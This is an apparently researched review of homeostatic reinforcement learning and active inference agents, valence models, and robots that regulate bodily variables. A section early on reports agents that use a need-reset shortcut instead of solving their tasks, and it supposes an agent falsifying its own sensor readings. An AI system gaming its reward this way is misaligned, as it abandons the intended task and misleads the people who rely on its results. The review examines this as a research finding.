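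The squared distance they used corresponds to *n* = 2 and *m* = 1, so being short of one nutrient doesn't reduce the reward for the other. The agents also struggled when the food changed. Blue balls had supplied the blue nutrient during training, but in the test all the balls had the same contents. Some agents kept collecting blue balls even when these mostly supplied a nutrient they already had too much of.

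The review *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes another way to handle conflict between needs, in which each need has its own learner and the learners compete to choose the action.

### When an agent can relieve a need directly

Rewarding an agent for relieving its needs can fail if it finds a shortcut. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) gave agents three artificial needs, which they could relieve by seeing new views, picking up objects and opening doors. The needs were meant to help the agents with tasks such as finding a key and reaching a goal behind a locked door. Some agents could also reset all their needs with a single action.

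Agents solved the locked-door task in 71 of 80 runs without the reset action and in 2 of 80 with it. In a second task, they succeeded in all 20 runs without the action and in none of 20 with it.

Solving the task could earn more reward than giving up on it. An agent can't collect more relief than the drive it starts with, which was 0.75 here, and Metoyer found a solution that earned more than this on every map he checked. The best plans used the reset once or twice and still finished the task, but the learning algorithm failed to find them. Penalizing the agent 0.1 for each use of the reset restored performance in every run.

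An active inference agent might falsify its own readings instead of meeting its body's needs. Its preferences are about the readings, so an action that set them all to "full" would score well whether or not the agent had eaten. The AffectWorld agents have no such action, so their survival doesn't show whether an agent would use one.

### What a fair comparison would need

The two methods are more alike than their different terms suggest. Keramati and Gutkin point out that their drive, *D*, can be read as surprise if the probability of finding an animal in a given bodily state is proportional to *e*<sup>−*D*</sup>. States far from the set point are then improbable, and reducing drive also reduces surprise. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* makes the same connection. A modeler could therefore convert a homeostatic drive into prior preferences, or prior preferences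 into a drive.

The August agents come even closer to reward-seeking. Their planner didn't value information, so a reward-maximising planner would score the plans the same way if its reward were the logarithm of the preference. The August results are therefore evidence for directing precision at urgent needs, but not for choosing active inference over reward maximisation.

When an agent is uncertain about its body, active inference gives it an explicit belief about each need, besides a way it can value information, and precision is already part of the equations. *Life-inspired Interoceptive Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous and Adaptive Agents* (2023) describes active inference and homeostatic methods as differing in emphasis, with active inference focusing on how beliefs change and homeostatic methods on the role of internal states. Grimbly and colleagues accept that a reinforcement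 learner could also receive body signals and a homeostatic reward.

Neither AffectWorld experiment included such a learner, and results from other studies can't make up for its absence. Yoshida and colleagues trained their simulated animals for about 150 million steps, nearly three months of simulated time. An AffectWorld agent in the August experiment had at most 6,000 steps. But the simulated animals had to learn to walk, while the AffectWorld agent started with a correct model of how its body works.

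A fair test would put the active inference agent and the reinforcement learner in the same world, with the same noisy signals and the same amount of experience. Both agents or neither would get the body's dynamics in advance. The reinforcement learner would also need a way to estimate its needs from past readings, since otherwise the test would mostly measure the advantage of having a memory. Such a test could show whether information-seeking and shifting precision help an agent survive, or whether a good drive function is enough.

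### The limits of these worlds

AffectWorld is simple enough for the agent to score every plan. With five actions, the August agent has only 125 three-step plans, but it would have almost 10 million if it looked ten steps ahead. Real animals plan over much longer periods, so an agent that had to store food for winter would need a different planner.

The programmers decided what the agent's needs are, how fast they drain, which states it prefers and how to recognise the most urgent need. The agent doesn't discover for itself that it has a body or that food relieves hunger. A hand-written rule directs its precision, and Grimbly and colleagues say it is an open question whether an agent would learn the same rule for itself. They also warn that the rule depends on accurate beliefs. An agent that was wrong about which need was most urgent could sharpen the wrong signal.

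The body in AffectWorld doesn't weaken as its reserves fall, so an agent one step from starvation moves as well as one that has just eaten. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) argues that a homeostatic agent should have a vulnerable body, for which "it gets harder to take care of oneself as one falls apart". The order in which such an agent met its needs would also affect whether it could still meet the rest.

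## How agents model their own condition and confidence

The AffectWorld agents estimate how hungry they are, but not how good they are at finding food. People usually have some idea of both. Researchers use "self-model" for either kind of estimate, and also for beliefs about what sort of creature or person one is. An agent can have any one of these without the others, so we learn little from the claim that it has a self-model.

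### What agents know about themselves

An estimate of the body's current state is the simplest kind of self-model. The AffectWorld agents have one, and they also learn what their body readings mean, but they never act to learn it. Whyte and colleagues include a term called novelty in expected free energy, which improves the score of plans that would teach the agent something about how its own model should work. Grimbly and colleagues left this term out of their October experiment. An agent that had it might let its food run low to learn what the readings near starvation look like, at the risk of dying.

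In *Simulating Emotions*, Smith, Parr and Friston (2019) modelled a more abstract estimate of one's own condition. Their agent learns emotion concepts and uses them to classify its affective responses, much as a person might work out that she is feeling anger. They left explaining how an affective response arises and reaches consciousness to later work.

An agent's estimate of how well its actions are working is separate from its estimate of its bodily condition. A starving agent, for example, can be certain that food is one step away. In *Deeply Felt Affect*, Hesp, Smith and colleagues (2021) built an agent that estimates how much it can trust its own plans, and they treat that estimate as the basis of valence.

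An agent could have a lasting belief about what kind of thing it is, such as "my body is fragile" or "I can cope". To have one, it would need to treat that claim as one hypothesis among others and revise it as evidence came in. Within active inference, this kind of self-model exists mostly as theory, though every active inference agent has something that resembles it. Whyte and colleagues describe an organism's characteristic body and behaviour as a model that gives high probability to the states such an organism usually occupies. In this sense, a fish expects to be in water, but it need not believe that it is a fish. Similarly, an AffectWorld agent has preferences that suit a creature that must breathe, but no belief that it is such a creature.

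| Agent | Estimates its bodily state | Estimates how well its actions are working | Has a lasting belief about what it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| AffectWorld forager (Grimbly and colleagues) | Yes: food, water and oxygen | No | No |
| Spider-watching agent (Allen and colleagues) | Yes: heart phase and arousal | No | No |
| Agent with a stress hormone (Khan and Lowe) | Yes: hunger and need for company | Partly: cortisol rises when its actions look equally good | No |
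| Agent with emotion concepts (Smith, Parr and Friston) | Yes, as a category of emotion | No | No |
| Maze rat (Hesp and colleagues) | No | Yes | No |

The maze rat, the agent with the most developed estimate of its own success, has no bodily needs. It never gets hungry, and food matters to it only because its designers made food a preferred outcome.

### Confidence as a source of valence

In the earlier example, the agent chose between eating and waiting with its policy precision, γ, fixed at 4. Hesp and colleagues instead have the agent infer γ. They call it an estimate of "subjective fitness", because an agent whose model suits its world can safely follow its plan scores strictly.

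The evidence comes from what happens after the agent acts. An active inference agent treats the plan it is following as one more hidden thing to infer, so an observation makes a plan more probable if the plan predicted it well. If the observation shifts probability towards plans with good scores, the agent has reason to trust its scores more. Hesp and colleagues call the resulting update affective charge. In the notation used for the gridworld agent, it is

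$$\text{AC} = \sum_{\pi}\big[P(\pi) - P(\pi \mid o)\big]\,G(\pi) \qquad\qquad \frac{1}{\gamma_{\text{new}}} = \frac{1}{\gamma} - \text{AC}$$

*P(π)* is the probability of a plan before the observation, *P(π | o)* is its probability afterwards, and *G(π)* is its expected free energy, a score that is better when lower. The charge is the average score of the agent's plans before the observation minus the average after it. When the charge is positive, the agent's beliefs have shifted towards better plans, and its policy precision rises.

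For the agent that chose between eating and waiting, the two plans scored 0.021 and 0.556. The next table shows one pass of the update after each possible reading.

| | Probability that it is following the plan to eat | Average score | Affective charge | Policy precision | Chance of choosing to eat next time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reading | 0.89 | 0.077 | | 4.0 | 0.89 |
| Reads "fed" | 0.93 | 0.060 | +0.017 | 4.3 | 0.91 |
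| Reads "hungry" | 0.68 | 0.192 | −0.115 | 2.7 | 0.81 |

A "hungry" reading is more likely after waiting than after eating, so it is evidence that the agent is on the worse plan. The agent therefore loses confidence and becomes less consistent about eating. Variational free energy can't by itself determine whether confidence should rise or fall, because the divergence between a belief and an observation is never negative and doesn't indicate whether the mismatch was good or bad for the agent.

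The bad reading has a much larger effect than the good one, but the agent expects to read "fed" about 87% of the time. If its model is right, the small rises and occasional large falls average out, and its expected charge over time is zero. It gets a run of positive charges only if things go better than its model predicts. This resembles how people get used to good fortune.

Hesp and colleagues also give the agent a memory of how well things have been going. A higher level of its model includes valence as a hidden state, with affective charge as evidence about it. The agent's belief about this state sets its confidence before the next attempt. If the "going badly" state set γ to 1 and the "going well" state set it to 4, the agent in the example would eat 63% of the time in the first state and 89% in the second, before anything new had happened. The belief works like a mood, in that recent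 results affect how the agent approaches its next decision.

In the simulation, a rat had to learn which arm of a T-shaped maze held the food, and it could visit a cue to find out. While the food stayed in the same arm, the rat's confidence grew, its valence became positive and it began to go straight to the food. When the food moved to the other arm, the rat's affective charge turned negative, its valence fell, and it went back to checking the cue until it had learned the new location.

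Losing confidence was useful here, because a rat that stuck to its old plan would have kept going to the wrong arm. The pattern also looks like disappointment followed by caution, but the designers built the link between failure, charge and confidence into the model, so the drop after the food moved was almost inevitable. Hesp and colleagues claim only that the simulation behaves plausibly, which they call face validity. As a next step, they propose fitting the model to people's behaviour and brain responses.

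### Valence as falling free energy

An earlier definition needs no plans at all. Joffily and Coricelli (2013), in *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle*, define valence as the rate at which free energy falls. If free energy is dropping, the state is good, and if it is rising, the state is bad. They then use the change in that rate to distinguish emotions:

| | Free energy is falling | Free energy is rising |
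|---|---|---|
| Faster and faster | Hope | Fear |
| Slower and slower | Happiness | Unhappiness |

Relief occurs when free energy stops rising and starts to fall, and disappointment occurs when it stops falling and starts to rise. Each level of a hierarchical model has its own free energy, so a single event can be good at one level and bad at another. For example, a hard run could be unpleasant as a bodily sensation and pleasant as progress towards a goal.

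In Joffily and Coricelli's scheme, valence controls how fast the agent learns. When free energy rises, the agent becomes less certain of its beliefs, so new evidence changes them more, and the opposite happens when free energy falls. This replaces an explicit estimate of how changeable the world is. For Hesp and colleagues, valence instead controls how strictly the agent follows its plans.

The two definitions can give opposite answers. Suppose that the agent in the eating example gets hiccups after one meal in ten and after one wait in a hundred, and doesn't mind them. Suppose too that its beliefs are exact, so that its free energy equals its surprise. Its surprise is 0.09 nats at a step without hiccups and 2.40 nats at a step with them. Hiccups therefore raise free energy, which makes them bad by Joffily and Coricelli's definition. But they are also strong evidence that the agent is on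 its better plan. They raise the probability of that plan from 0.89 to 0.99 and give an affective charge of +0.05, which makes them good by Hesp and colleagues' definition. The second definition seems closer to ordinary experience here, because a harmless surprise that confirms a good choice isn't usually unpleasant.

The two accounts also differ on lasting misery. Joffily and Coricelli accept that a state with constant free energy is neutral even if the free energy is high, so someone in severe pain that never changes would have neutral valence. Hesp and colleagues' agent infers its valence from its level of confidence as well as from changes in it, so its valence can stay negative after its confidence stops changing.

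But affective charge doesn't measure how bad an agent's whole situation is. It responds to evidence that the agent is on a better or worse plan than it thought, so adding the same amount to every plan's score never changes it. Suppose an agent is underwater with no land in reach, and every plan open to it scores 10. The average score is 10 before and after any observation, so the charge is zero. It would also be zero if every plan scored 0 because the agent was safe whatever it did. A defender could reply that the drowning agent would have lost confidence on the way to this point. That may be true, but once there, it has the same charge as the safe agent.

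Falling free energy isn't a reliable sign that an agent's body is doing well. Joffily and Coricelli assume that an agent expects the states it wants, so drowning should surprise it. AffectWorld keeps preferences separate from the model of how the body works. If an agent there runs out of food exactly as it predicted, its free energy need not rise as it starves.

*Metacognitive Feelings*, a paper on predictive theories of feeling, treats interoceptive theories and theories based on changes in prediction error as compatible. In its view, interoceptive theories explain how the body's signals are processed, and the others explain valence. But the drowning agent suggests that valence also depends partly on the state of the body, because a measure of how well things are going would otherwise miss cases where everything is going equally badly.

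### Losing faith in one's body

In *Allostatic Self-efficacy*, Klaas Enno Stephan and colleagues apply the idea of monitoring one's own success to regulating the body. They use it to explain why fatigue and depression so often occur together.

The theory starts with dyshomeostasis, a lasting gap between the bodily state the brain expects and the one it senses. A chronic infection could cause this if neither the body's reflexes nor the person's behaviour brought inflammation down. The brain's model of the body then keeps making errors. A metacognitive layer, which monitors the rest of the model, uses these errors to update a belief about how well the brain can control the body. Stephan and colleagues call this belief allostatic self-efficacy.

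Fatigue is the early response. The brain infers that its regulation is failing, and the person feels exhausted and rests. This can be useful, as when someone with flu stays in bed, because rest reduces the demands on a struggling body. If the errors continue despite rest, the belief spreads from the body to the rest of life. The person comes to expect that nothing she does will help and becomes depressed. Stephan and colleagues compare this to learned helplessness, in which people or animals that have had no control over events stop trying even when they could succeed.

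If the agent in the eating example thinks that eating makes no difference, it eats only half the time, which an observer might take for apathy about food.

The theory also suggests why a belief in one's own helplessness might be hard to reverse. The belief can disturb stress hormones and molecules involved in inflammation, which affect the NMDA receptors that the brain seems to need for updating beliefs. This disturbance can then impede the learning that would correct the belief.

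The clinical evidence fits a link between fatigue and depression better than it fits the proposed order, in which fatigue comes first. Longitudinal studies that Stephan and colleagues cite found that each condition is a risk factor for the other. Depression could cause fatigue by disrupting the body, but the theory doesn't then explain why depression came first. Stephan and colleagues' simulation didn't test the order, since it covered only a reflex and a change in its set point, without a layer that monitors success. The heartbeat-tapping results of Smith and colleagues don't help much either. They suggest that patients give too little weight to signals from the body, which could happen whatever patients believe about their ability to control it.

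Stephan and colleagues propose testing this more directly by using brain imaging to estimate how strongly regions involved in interoception, bodily control and self-monitoring influence one another. A fault in sensing the body should produce a different pattern from a fault in judging one's control over it. If doctors could tell these faults apart, they might be able to treat two equally exhausted patients differently.

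*Feeling our place in the world* extends the idea to social life with a related active inference account of self-esteem, in which valence reflects how well people predict their own actions in a given situation. Accurate predictions feel good because they indicate that a person can act in line with her goals. The account has trouble explaining why someone who correctly expects to freeze in front of an audience feels terrible when she does. One could reply that the relevant prediction is the hopeful one built into her preferences, but then accuracy matters only because of what she wanted.

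### Conscious and unconscious regulation

None of these quantities has to be conscious. A brain could monitor its control over the body without feeling anything, just as it adjusts blood pressure, so the models need something that distinguishes felt regulation from unfelt regulation.

In *From Insentient Allostasis to Adaptive Bodily Selfhood*, the philosopher Ignacio Cea suggests that an agent regulates its body rigidly unless it can control the precision of bodily errors in real time and has a self-model that covers the future and its alternatives.

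Machines can meet Cea's conditions surprisingly easily. The AffectWorld agent with shifting precision sharpens the signal for its most urgent need at every step, so the precision of its bodily signals changes with context. It also predicts its food, water and oxygen under each three-step plan, including the plans it rejects. Cea could reply that three steps are too few, or that the agent only follows a hand-written rule. He could also reply that his conditions distinguish conscious regulation from other regulation within nervous systems, where other requirements for consciousness may already be in place. That reply is consistent with his wording, since he says only that conscious regulation "might additionally involve" these features.

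Any threshold for depth creates a problem. Newborn babies cry when they are hungry but can hardly plan ahead. If they feel hunger, as most people assume, the required depth must be small, and it becomes difficult to explain why the AffectWorld agent falls short.

Whyte and colleagues review active inference models of standard experiments in consciousness science and look for features that all the models share, instead of proposing a condition for consciousness. They argue that these shared features amount to a minimal theory of consciousness. They want it to cover what people are conscious of, global states such as wakefulness and sleep, and the experience of being a self. Most theories treat these three topics separately.

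Whyte and colleagues distinguish reflexes, which need only variational free energy, from planning, which needs expected free energy. This distinction would suit Cea, because the boundary between feeling and mere regulation could fall there. Whyte and colleagues don't use it for that purpose, though. They say their approach is less about how consciousness emerges than about the properties of systems that show phenomena associated with it. A theory built this way could describe what conscious processing in people involves, but showing that any system with the same properties is conscious would take a further argument.

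### From a variable to a feeling

Despite its title, Hesp and colleagues' *Deeply Felt Affect* shows only that a variable in a simulation rises and falls when a feeling might. For that variable to be felt valence, it would have to match valence across the full range of cases, and having it would have to be enough for feeling.

The drowning agent and the person in constant pain already count against the match between affective charge and feeling, and so do some everyday cases. A patient on her way to a painful procedure may be completely sure of what will happen and that she has made the right choice, and still feel awful. People also pay to feel uncertain on roller coasters. A more complicated model could probably handle these cases, for example by including predictions about the body. Fitting such models to people's moment-to-moment ratings of how they feel would show whether affective charge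 predicts those ratings better than reward size does.

It is harder to settle whether the variable is enough for feeling. Joffily and Coricelli's definition applies to very simple systems, such as the Bayesian thermostat that Buckley and colleagues programmed. The thermostat's free energy falls as it approaches its preferred temperature, so the definition gives it positive valence, classed first as hope and then, as its progress slows, as happiness. Few people would conclude that the thermostat enjoys this. Standard reinforcement learning programs also compute a signed error, which is positive when results are better than expected.

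Hesp and colleagues' definition excludes the thermostat, which has no plans to be confident about. But route-planning software could meet it by scoring routes, checking its predictions against traffic, and giving its scores less weight after a day of poor predictions. Someone who thinks affective charge is sufficient for feeling has to accept that such software would feel something, or add a requirement that the software doesn't meet.

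Deane (2021), in *Consciousness in active inference*, argues that consciousness arises in a system that evaluates how well its model fits the world at many levels and timescales, from correcting a hand movement to judging how much control it will have in an unfamiliar place. He calls this "subjective valuation". Route-planning software and the maze rat evaluate themselves at only one or two levels, so they would have little or none of it. But Deane's proposal identifies consciousness with a richer version of the same computation. If a program could track its confidence in one kind of plan without feeling anything, it is unclear why tracking its confidence in many kinds at once would make it feel something.

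Jiang and Luo (2025), in *Valence Computation as Higher-order Inference via Conceptual Self-Processing*, argue that prediction errors alone can't explain the subjective quality of emotion, and that valence comes from value judgements that depend on a concept of oneself. This would rule out valence in every agent in the table above, since none has a lasting belief about what it is, and it might rule it out in young babies too. It also conflicts with Solms's view that affect is the most basic form of consciousness and needs no such concepts. A program could also have a model state that represents things as going badly for itself, and we would still need to know why being in that state feels bad.

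Experiments on people can't close this gap, because the participants already feel things. If affective charge closely tracked their ratings of how they felt, that would show which brain computation goes with feeling good or bad. For a program, there are no independent ratings to compare with the charge. A programmer could make the maze rat display "I feel bad" whenever its charge was negative, but the message would match the charge perfectly only because it was another way of printing the same variable.

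## Robots and physical machines with bodily needs

All the agents described so far exist only in software, so nothing physical is damaged when one starves. A robot has a physical body that can overheat, lose power or wear out. Researchers have used active inference on real robots since about 2018, but almost all of this work deals with where the robot's limbs are. The experiments described below in which a robot manages its charge or heat used methods other than active inference.

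### Moving an arm by predicting it

Oliver, Lanillos and Cheng (2019), in *Active inference body perception and action for humanoid robots*, used active inference to control the iCub, a child-sized humanoid with cameras for eyes. The program estimates four joint angles, three in the arm and one in the torso. It predicts what the joint sensors should read and where the cameras should see a marker on the hand. It adjusts its estimates to reduce the prediction errors, weighting each error by its precision.

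To make the robot reach for an object, the program adds an expectation that the hand is moving towards it. This shifts the robot's estimate of its arm's position ahead of the real arm, and the motors then move the arm to close the gap. A brain that keeps predicting normal blood sugar would drive a reflex in the same way. According to the survey by Lanillos, Meo and colleagues (2021), *Active Inference in Robotics and Artificial Agents*, the drawback is that the robot's estimate of its own posture is wrong until it reaches the target.

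In one test, the iCub reached for four points ten times each. With joint sensors alone it missed some of them, because its model of the arm didn't quite match the real arm. With cameras alone it reached them all, but by indirect paths, and with both it took the shortest paths. Random errors of about 10 degrees in the joint readings made little difference, but errors of about 40 degrees made the arm oscillate.

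In another test, the active inference program left the iCub's hand 0.67 cm from its target on average, compared with 1.69 cm for the robot's standard software, which calculates the joint angles that should put the hand in the right place. But only the active inference program used the cameras to correct its movements, and the cameras also supplied the error measurements. The result shows the value of visual feedback, and another controller with the same feedback might have done as well.

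Other teams have used the approach to control a seven-joint industrial arm and mobile robots that stocked shelves. With it, the arm picked up and placed objects of unknown weight more reliably than with an established adaptive controller. Planning is harder on a real robot because scoring many possible futures takes so much computation. *Real-World Robot Control by Deep Active Inference* (2025) describes a robot that learns a small set of abstract actions from human demonstrations, so it has fewer plans to score when handling several objects.

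These successes are weak evidence for the theory that inspired them. Lanillos and colleagues show that if the belief jumps straight to the target, a simple version of the method becomes a proportional–integral controller, which is standard in industry and corrects an error according to its current size and how much error has built up.

The robots in this research mostly model their posture. Oliver and colleagues define the iCub's body configuration as its joint angles, and touch only triggers the hand to close. The survey's overview covers movement, navigation, planning, imitation and self-recognition, but includes no robot that has to keep an internal condition within bounds. An iCub running the reaching program would keep reaching while a motor overheated, unless a separate safety system stopped it.

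Research on faulty sensors comes closest to having a robot monitor its body's condition. In a simulation of a two-joint arm, the program detected when a camera or joint sensor produced unusually large prediction errors, then set that sensor's precision to zero and relied on the other one. This compensated for the damage but did not repair it. The program also raised false alarms, because prediction errors grow when someone gives the arm a new target.

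### Telling its own movements from someone else's

*Robot self/other distinction* (Lanillos, Pages and Cheng, 2020) tested whether a wheeled humanoid robot called TIAGo could tell if the moving arm in front of it was its own reflection. The program first learned how the camera image changes when the robot waves its arm. With the robot in front of a mirror, the program then learned where the moving shape should appear for each set of joint angles.

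At each step, the program compared the predicted position with the observed position. Small errors raised the estimated probability that the robot was looking at itself, and large ones lowered it sharply. The estimate also depended on whether the motion in the image matched the direction of the arm's movement. Lanillos and his colleagues tested the robot with a mirror, another robot and a person, and report that it told them apart reliably.

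The program ignores appearance, so a second robot that copied TIAGo's movements exactly and without delay would presumably pass as its reflection. Lanillos and his colleagues suggest that an agent can partly pass the mirror test without being self-conscious, and they don't claim that TIAGo is self-aware. They point out that a small fish, the cleaner wrasse, has passed the test. In a later summary, *Neuroscience-inspired perception-action in robotics* (2021), Lanillos and van Gerven say that robots can answer a basic form of "is this me?" but that no model properly reproduces the experience behind "did I do it?"

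Robot experiments have also led to a prediction about people. When an experimenter shifted the marker that the iCub treated as its hand, the arm moved the opposite way to compensate. Oliver and colleagues predicted that people in the rubber hand illusion would make similar involuntary movements, and Lanillos and van Gerven report evidence that they do.

### Building a self from its parts

Jun Tani, a roboticist at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, was building similar robots while Friston was developing the free energy principle. In an early experiment, Tani's group trained a neural network to predict what a robot would see and how its joints would move during several actions. When the surroundings changed, the robot switched to the matching action in real time.

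In a later simulation, Wataru Ohata and Tani had a humanoid robot and a person imitate each other, and varied how much weight the robot's network gave to complexity (how far beliefs move from the prior) relative to accuracy. When the two disagreed, the robot kept to its own movement if complexity had more weight and followed the person if it had less. The 2021 survey describes the robot as having stronger agency when complexity has more weight, but the experiment shows only that this setting makes it more persistent.

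In *From Biological to Synthetic Neurorobotics Approaches*, White and Tani (2017) argue from Tani's robot experiments that a self emerges when predictions break down, because the mismatch between what an agent expected and what happened separates the agent from its world. This is a philosophical interpretation of the experiments, which measured movement and prediction. They also think that the free energy principle alone can't explain consciousness.

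In an essay for Aeon, Tony Prescott, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, divides the human self into parts, much as Seth and Friston do, and proposes rebuilding them in robots. His group has worked on some of these parts with the iCub robot, but the complete robot self is still a proposal.

Prescott thinks the simplest kind of self evolved because it helps animals survive. It stops a hungry animal from eating itself, and it lets an electric fish tell disturbances caused by its own tail from those caused by prey. He concludes that an AI without a body could never have a self like ours, but that a robot might.

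Prescott's argument rests mainly on the boundary between the body and everything else, whereas Seth and Tsakiris emphasise the need to regulate what is inside that boundary. The robot TIAGo can roughly distinguish its body from everything else but has no bodily needs, so it could partly meet Prescott's condition without meeting theirs at all.

### Robots that manage charge and heat

Robots that manage their own energy are older than active inference. In the late 1940s, the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter built small wheeled "tortoises" designed to return to a lit hutch when their batteries ran low. They used simple circuits with no model of the world, and a flat battery stopped them without destroying them.

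Stovold, O'Keefe and Timmis (2018), in *Cognitively-inspired homeostatic architecture can balance conflicting needs in robots*, gave a small wheeled robot two conflicting needs. A red lamp in its arena marked both a charging station and a hot area, so the robot had to charge without overheating. Each step under the lamp raised its charge by 0.3 and its temperature by 1.3, while each step elsewhere lowered them by 0.1 and 0.8. At these rates, the robot can survive in the long run only if it spends between 25% and about 38% of its time under the lamp.

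The controller simulates a flock of dots that moves between two points, one for each need, and doesn't use active inference. As a need becomes more urgent, its point attracts the flock more strongly, and the flock's position determines whether the robot seeks the lamp or flees it. The robot learns which colour to look for by linking past changes in its readings to the colour of the light.

In 13 runs of up to 29 minutes, this robot failed once. A robot that reacted only when a reading crossed a fixed threshold failed in six of 13 runs. The difference in survival times was statistically significant, but the samples were small and the threshold controller was a simple baseline.

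Stovold and colleagues used a real robot but simulated its needs. They didn't use the actual battery level because data might have been lost if the battery died. The robot "overheated" when a number in the program reached 55. Failure ended the trial but didn't harm the robot.

Stovold and colleagues also describe earlier robots with simulated hormones. Some changed their general behaviour as a hormone level changed, and others avoided obstacles using hormones that spread through a simulated body. These controllers didn't use active inference either. Their hormones were signals, so an abnormal level might lead to a collision but wouldn't damage the robot directly.

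### Making machines vulnerable

Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio argued in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019) that engineers should make robots more vulnerable. Robots usually have rigid, tough bodies and goals chosen by someone else. Man and Damasio proposed soft bodies full of sensors that could register damage in detail, and controllers whose overriding goal is to keep those bodies working. They suggested such a machine might have something equivalent to feelings, which would help it judge what is good or bad for it.

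That paper was a proposal, and the experiments that followed used software. In *Need is All You Need* (2022), Man, Damasio and Hartmut Neven trained a neural network to classify images and let its classifications affect its own learning rate, so a mistake could impair its ability to learn. This network adapted better than an ordinary one when the correct labels kept changing, and its advantage was largest when they changed fastest.

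Man also worked on *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, in which simulated agents had to keep themselves fed. They helped a partner only when its distress affected their own condition, not when they merely observed it.

These experiments support the claim that vulnerability can be useful, but they don't test whether a vulnerable machine would have feelings or whether a soft body would add anything that a simulated one lacks.

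### Interoceptive signals for ordinary AI

In the April review *Interoceptive machine framework*, Candia-Rivera (2026) proposes giving AI systems interoceptive signals whether or not they have anything like a body. A signal counts as interoceptive because of what it does. It has to track whether the system can keep operating and affect the system's behavior. A program's uncertainty or computing load could therefore qualify alongside a robot's battery level, but a temperature display that nothing responds to would not.

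The framework combines three functions: keeping internal variables within bounds, anticipating threats to them, and exploring to learn how they behave. In its simplest form, the system's reward is

$$r_t = r_{\text{task}} - \lambda\, c_H(v_t)$$

Here *r*<sub>task</sub> is the reward for the task, *v<sub>t</sub>* is the set of internal variables at time *t*, *c<sub>H</sub>* is the penalty when those variables are out of bounds, and λ is the weight on that penalty.

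Candia-Rivera says this may ensure that success at the task can't make up for severe internal instability. The formula doesn't guarantee this, because if λ is 1 and overheating subtracts 5 points, an action that earns 10 points still has a net score of 5. The full design adds a layer that is meant to put stability first, but the published rule for combining the three functions is also a weighted sum, so it protects the system only if the weight on stability rises far enough in an emergency.

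The review makes the testable prediction that the three functions together will outperform any one or two of them when a system must stay stable, adapt and explore at once. It reports no experiment of its own. Candia-Rivera does not claim that such systems would be conscious, and says that artificial systems have no "existential concern".

### Comparing oxygen, a battery and a number

People describe all of these machines as having needs, but they use the word for quite different things. The next table compares an animal's oxygen, a robot's real battery and an energy level in a program.

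| | Oxygen in an animal | Charge in a robot's battery | Energy level in a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it matter physically to the system? | Yes, brain cells start dying within minutes without it | Yes, the motors and computer stop without it | Only if a programmer makes something depend on it |
| Who set its bounds? | Nobody; they follow from how evolution shaped the body's chemistry | The battery's chemistry and its manufacturer | The programmer |
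| Does the system repair itself? | Yes, within limits | Usually not; people replace worn parts | No, and the number doesn't wear out |
| Can someone reset it? | Only briefly, before lasting damage | Usually, by recharging or replacing the battery | Yes, exactly and at any time |

A physical body alone doesn't put a machine in the middle column. The robot that Stovold and colleagues tested had a real battery, but its controller regulated a simulated one, so its needs belong in the last column with AffectWorld's hunger. The network that learned worse after its own mistakes is harder to classify, because its variable affects how well it works, but anyone with a saved copy can undo the damage.

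Some of the differences are matters of degree. Tardigrades, which are microscopic animals, can survive drying out and may resume normal life when they get wet years later. Draining a lithium battery too far can damage it permanently. A programmer could make a failure irreversible by having a program delete its only copy when its energy reached zero. But the programmer would have chosen to link deletion to zero energy, and could remove that link without changing how the rest of the program worked.

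Machines differ most from animals in self-repair. In *Self-healing soft pneumatic robots* (2017), Seppe Terryn, Bram Vanderborght and colleagues made soft robot parts from a rubbery polymer whose cuts close when someone heats it. The parts don't make new material or supply the heat themselves.

A battery powers the computer that manages it, much as oxygen keeps alive the brain cells that control breathing. But a robot left uncharged for a month still has its parts and stored program, while an animal without oxygen soon loses those brain cells.

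## The argument that such an agent would feel

A robot can keep its battery charged without feeling anything, but Mark Solms and his colleagues think one way of regulating needs amounts to feeling, whether a brain or a program does it. Solms and Karl Friston proposed the idea in a 2018 paper. Solms expanded it in a 2019 article on the "hard problem", the philosopher David Chalmers's name for the question of why brain processes come with experience. Solms's 2021 book *The Hidden Spring* added a plan for building a conscious machine, and in September 2026 he and his colleagues applied the argument to their own program.

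The argument comes to five claims:

1. Feeling is the basic form of consciousness, and the other forms depend on it.
2. The function of feeling is to register how well an organism is meeting its needs when its reflexes and habits don't tell it what to do.
3. Anything that performs this function has states that are good or bad for it, that differ in quality from need to need, and that become salient one at a time.
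4. If a system with such states also has to infer its own condition, it has a point of view, so there is something it is like to be that system.
5. The function doesn't require living tissue, so engineers could build a system that feels.

### Why start with feeling

Solms begins by contrasting feeling with seeing. People can perceive things without being aware of them. For example, a word flashed for a few milliseconds can influence what someone does next. Solms therefore agrees with Chalmers that explaining how the brain processes images will never explain why seeing comes with experience. But he thinks nobody can have a feeling without feeling it, so an explanation of how feeling works would also explain why there is experience.

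Solms bases the claim that feeling comes first on the contested evidence from brain damage, and also on electrical stimulation of the upper brainstem. Closer To Truth's *Solms's Affect as the Hidden Spring of Consciousness* describes a patient with Parkinson's disease who fell into despair within seconds of being stimulated there and recovered shortly after the stimulation stopped. The main psychiatric drugs also act on chemicals that brainstem nuclei supply to the rest of the brain. But the stimulated and medicated patients had a working cortex, so this evidence shows that the brainstem can change what a person feels, but doesn't show that it can feel on its own.

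The claim that there are no unfelt feelings is true by definition, so it doesn't identify which physical states are feelings. Solms and colleagues accept that some affective functions can run unconsciously, and base their argument on feeling alone. Solms denies that his point is only about words, arguing that all consciousness depends on the part of the brain that generates affect. Even if he is right about the anatomy, to apply the argument to a program he also has to show that feeling depends on what this tissue does and not on some other property of it.

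### What feeling is for

Solms's main example of that job is suffocation. Breathing is normally automatic, but breathing harder doesn't help an animal in a burning building. An animal that has never been in a fire can't know from instinct or experience which way to run. Some animals will happen to run the right way and pass on their genes. The others could have survived if they had been able to tell, as they moved, whether things were getting better or worse. According to *Précis of The Hidden Spring* (Solms, 2021), the feeling of suffocation makes this possible. It eases or intensifies as the animal moves, so the animal can change its mind before it dies.

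Solms thinks that regulation can happen without feeling. He says that thermostats aren't conscious, that some living things probably aren't either, and that people regulate their blood pressure without feeling it. In his view, an animal needs feeling only when it faces a problem for which it has no ready-made response.

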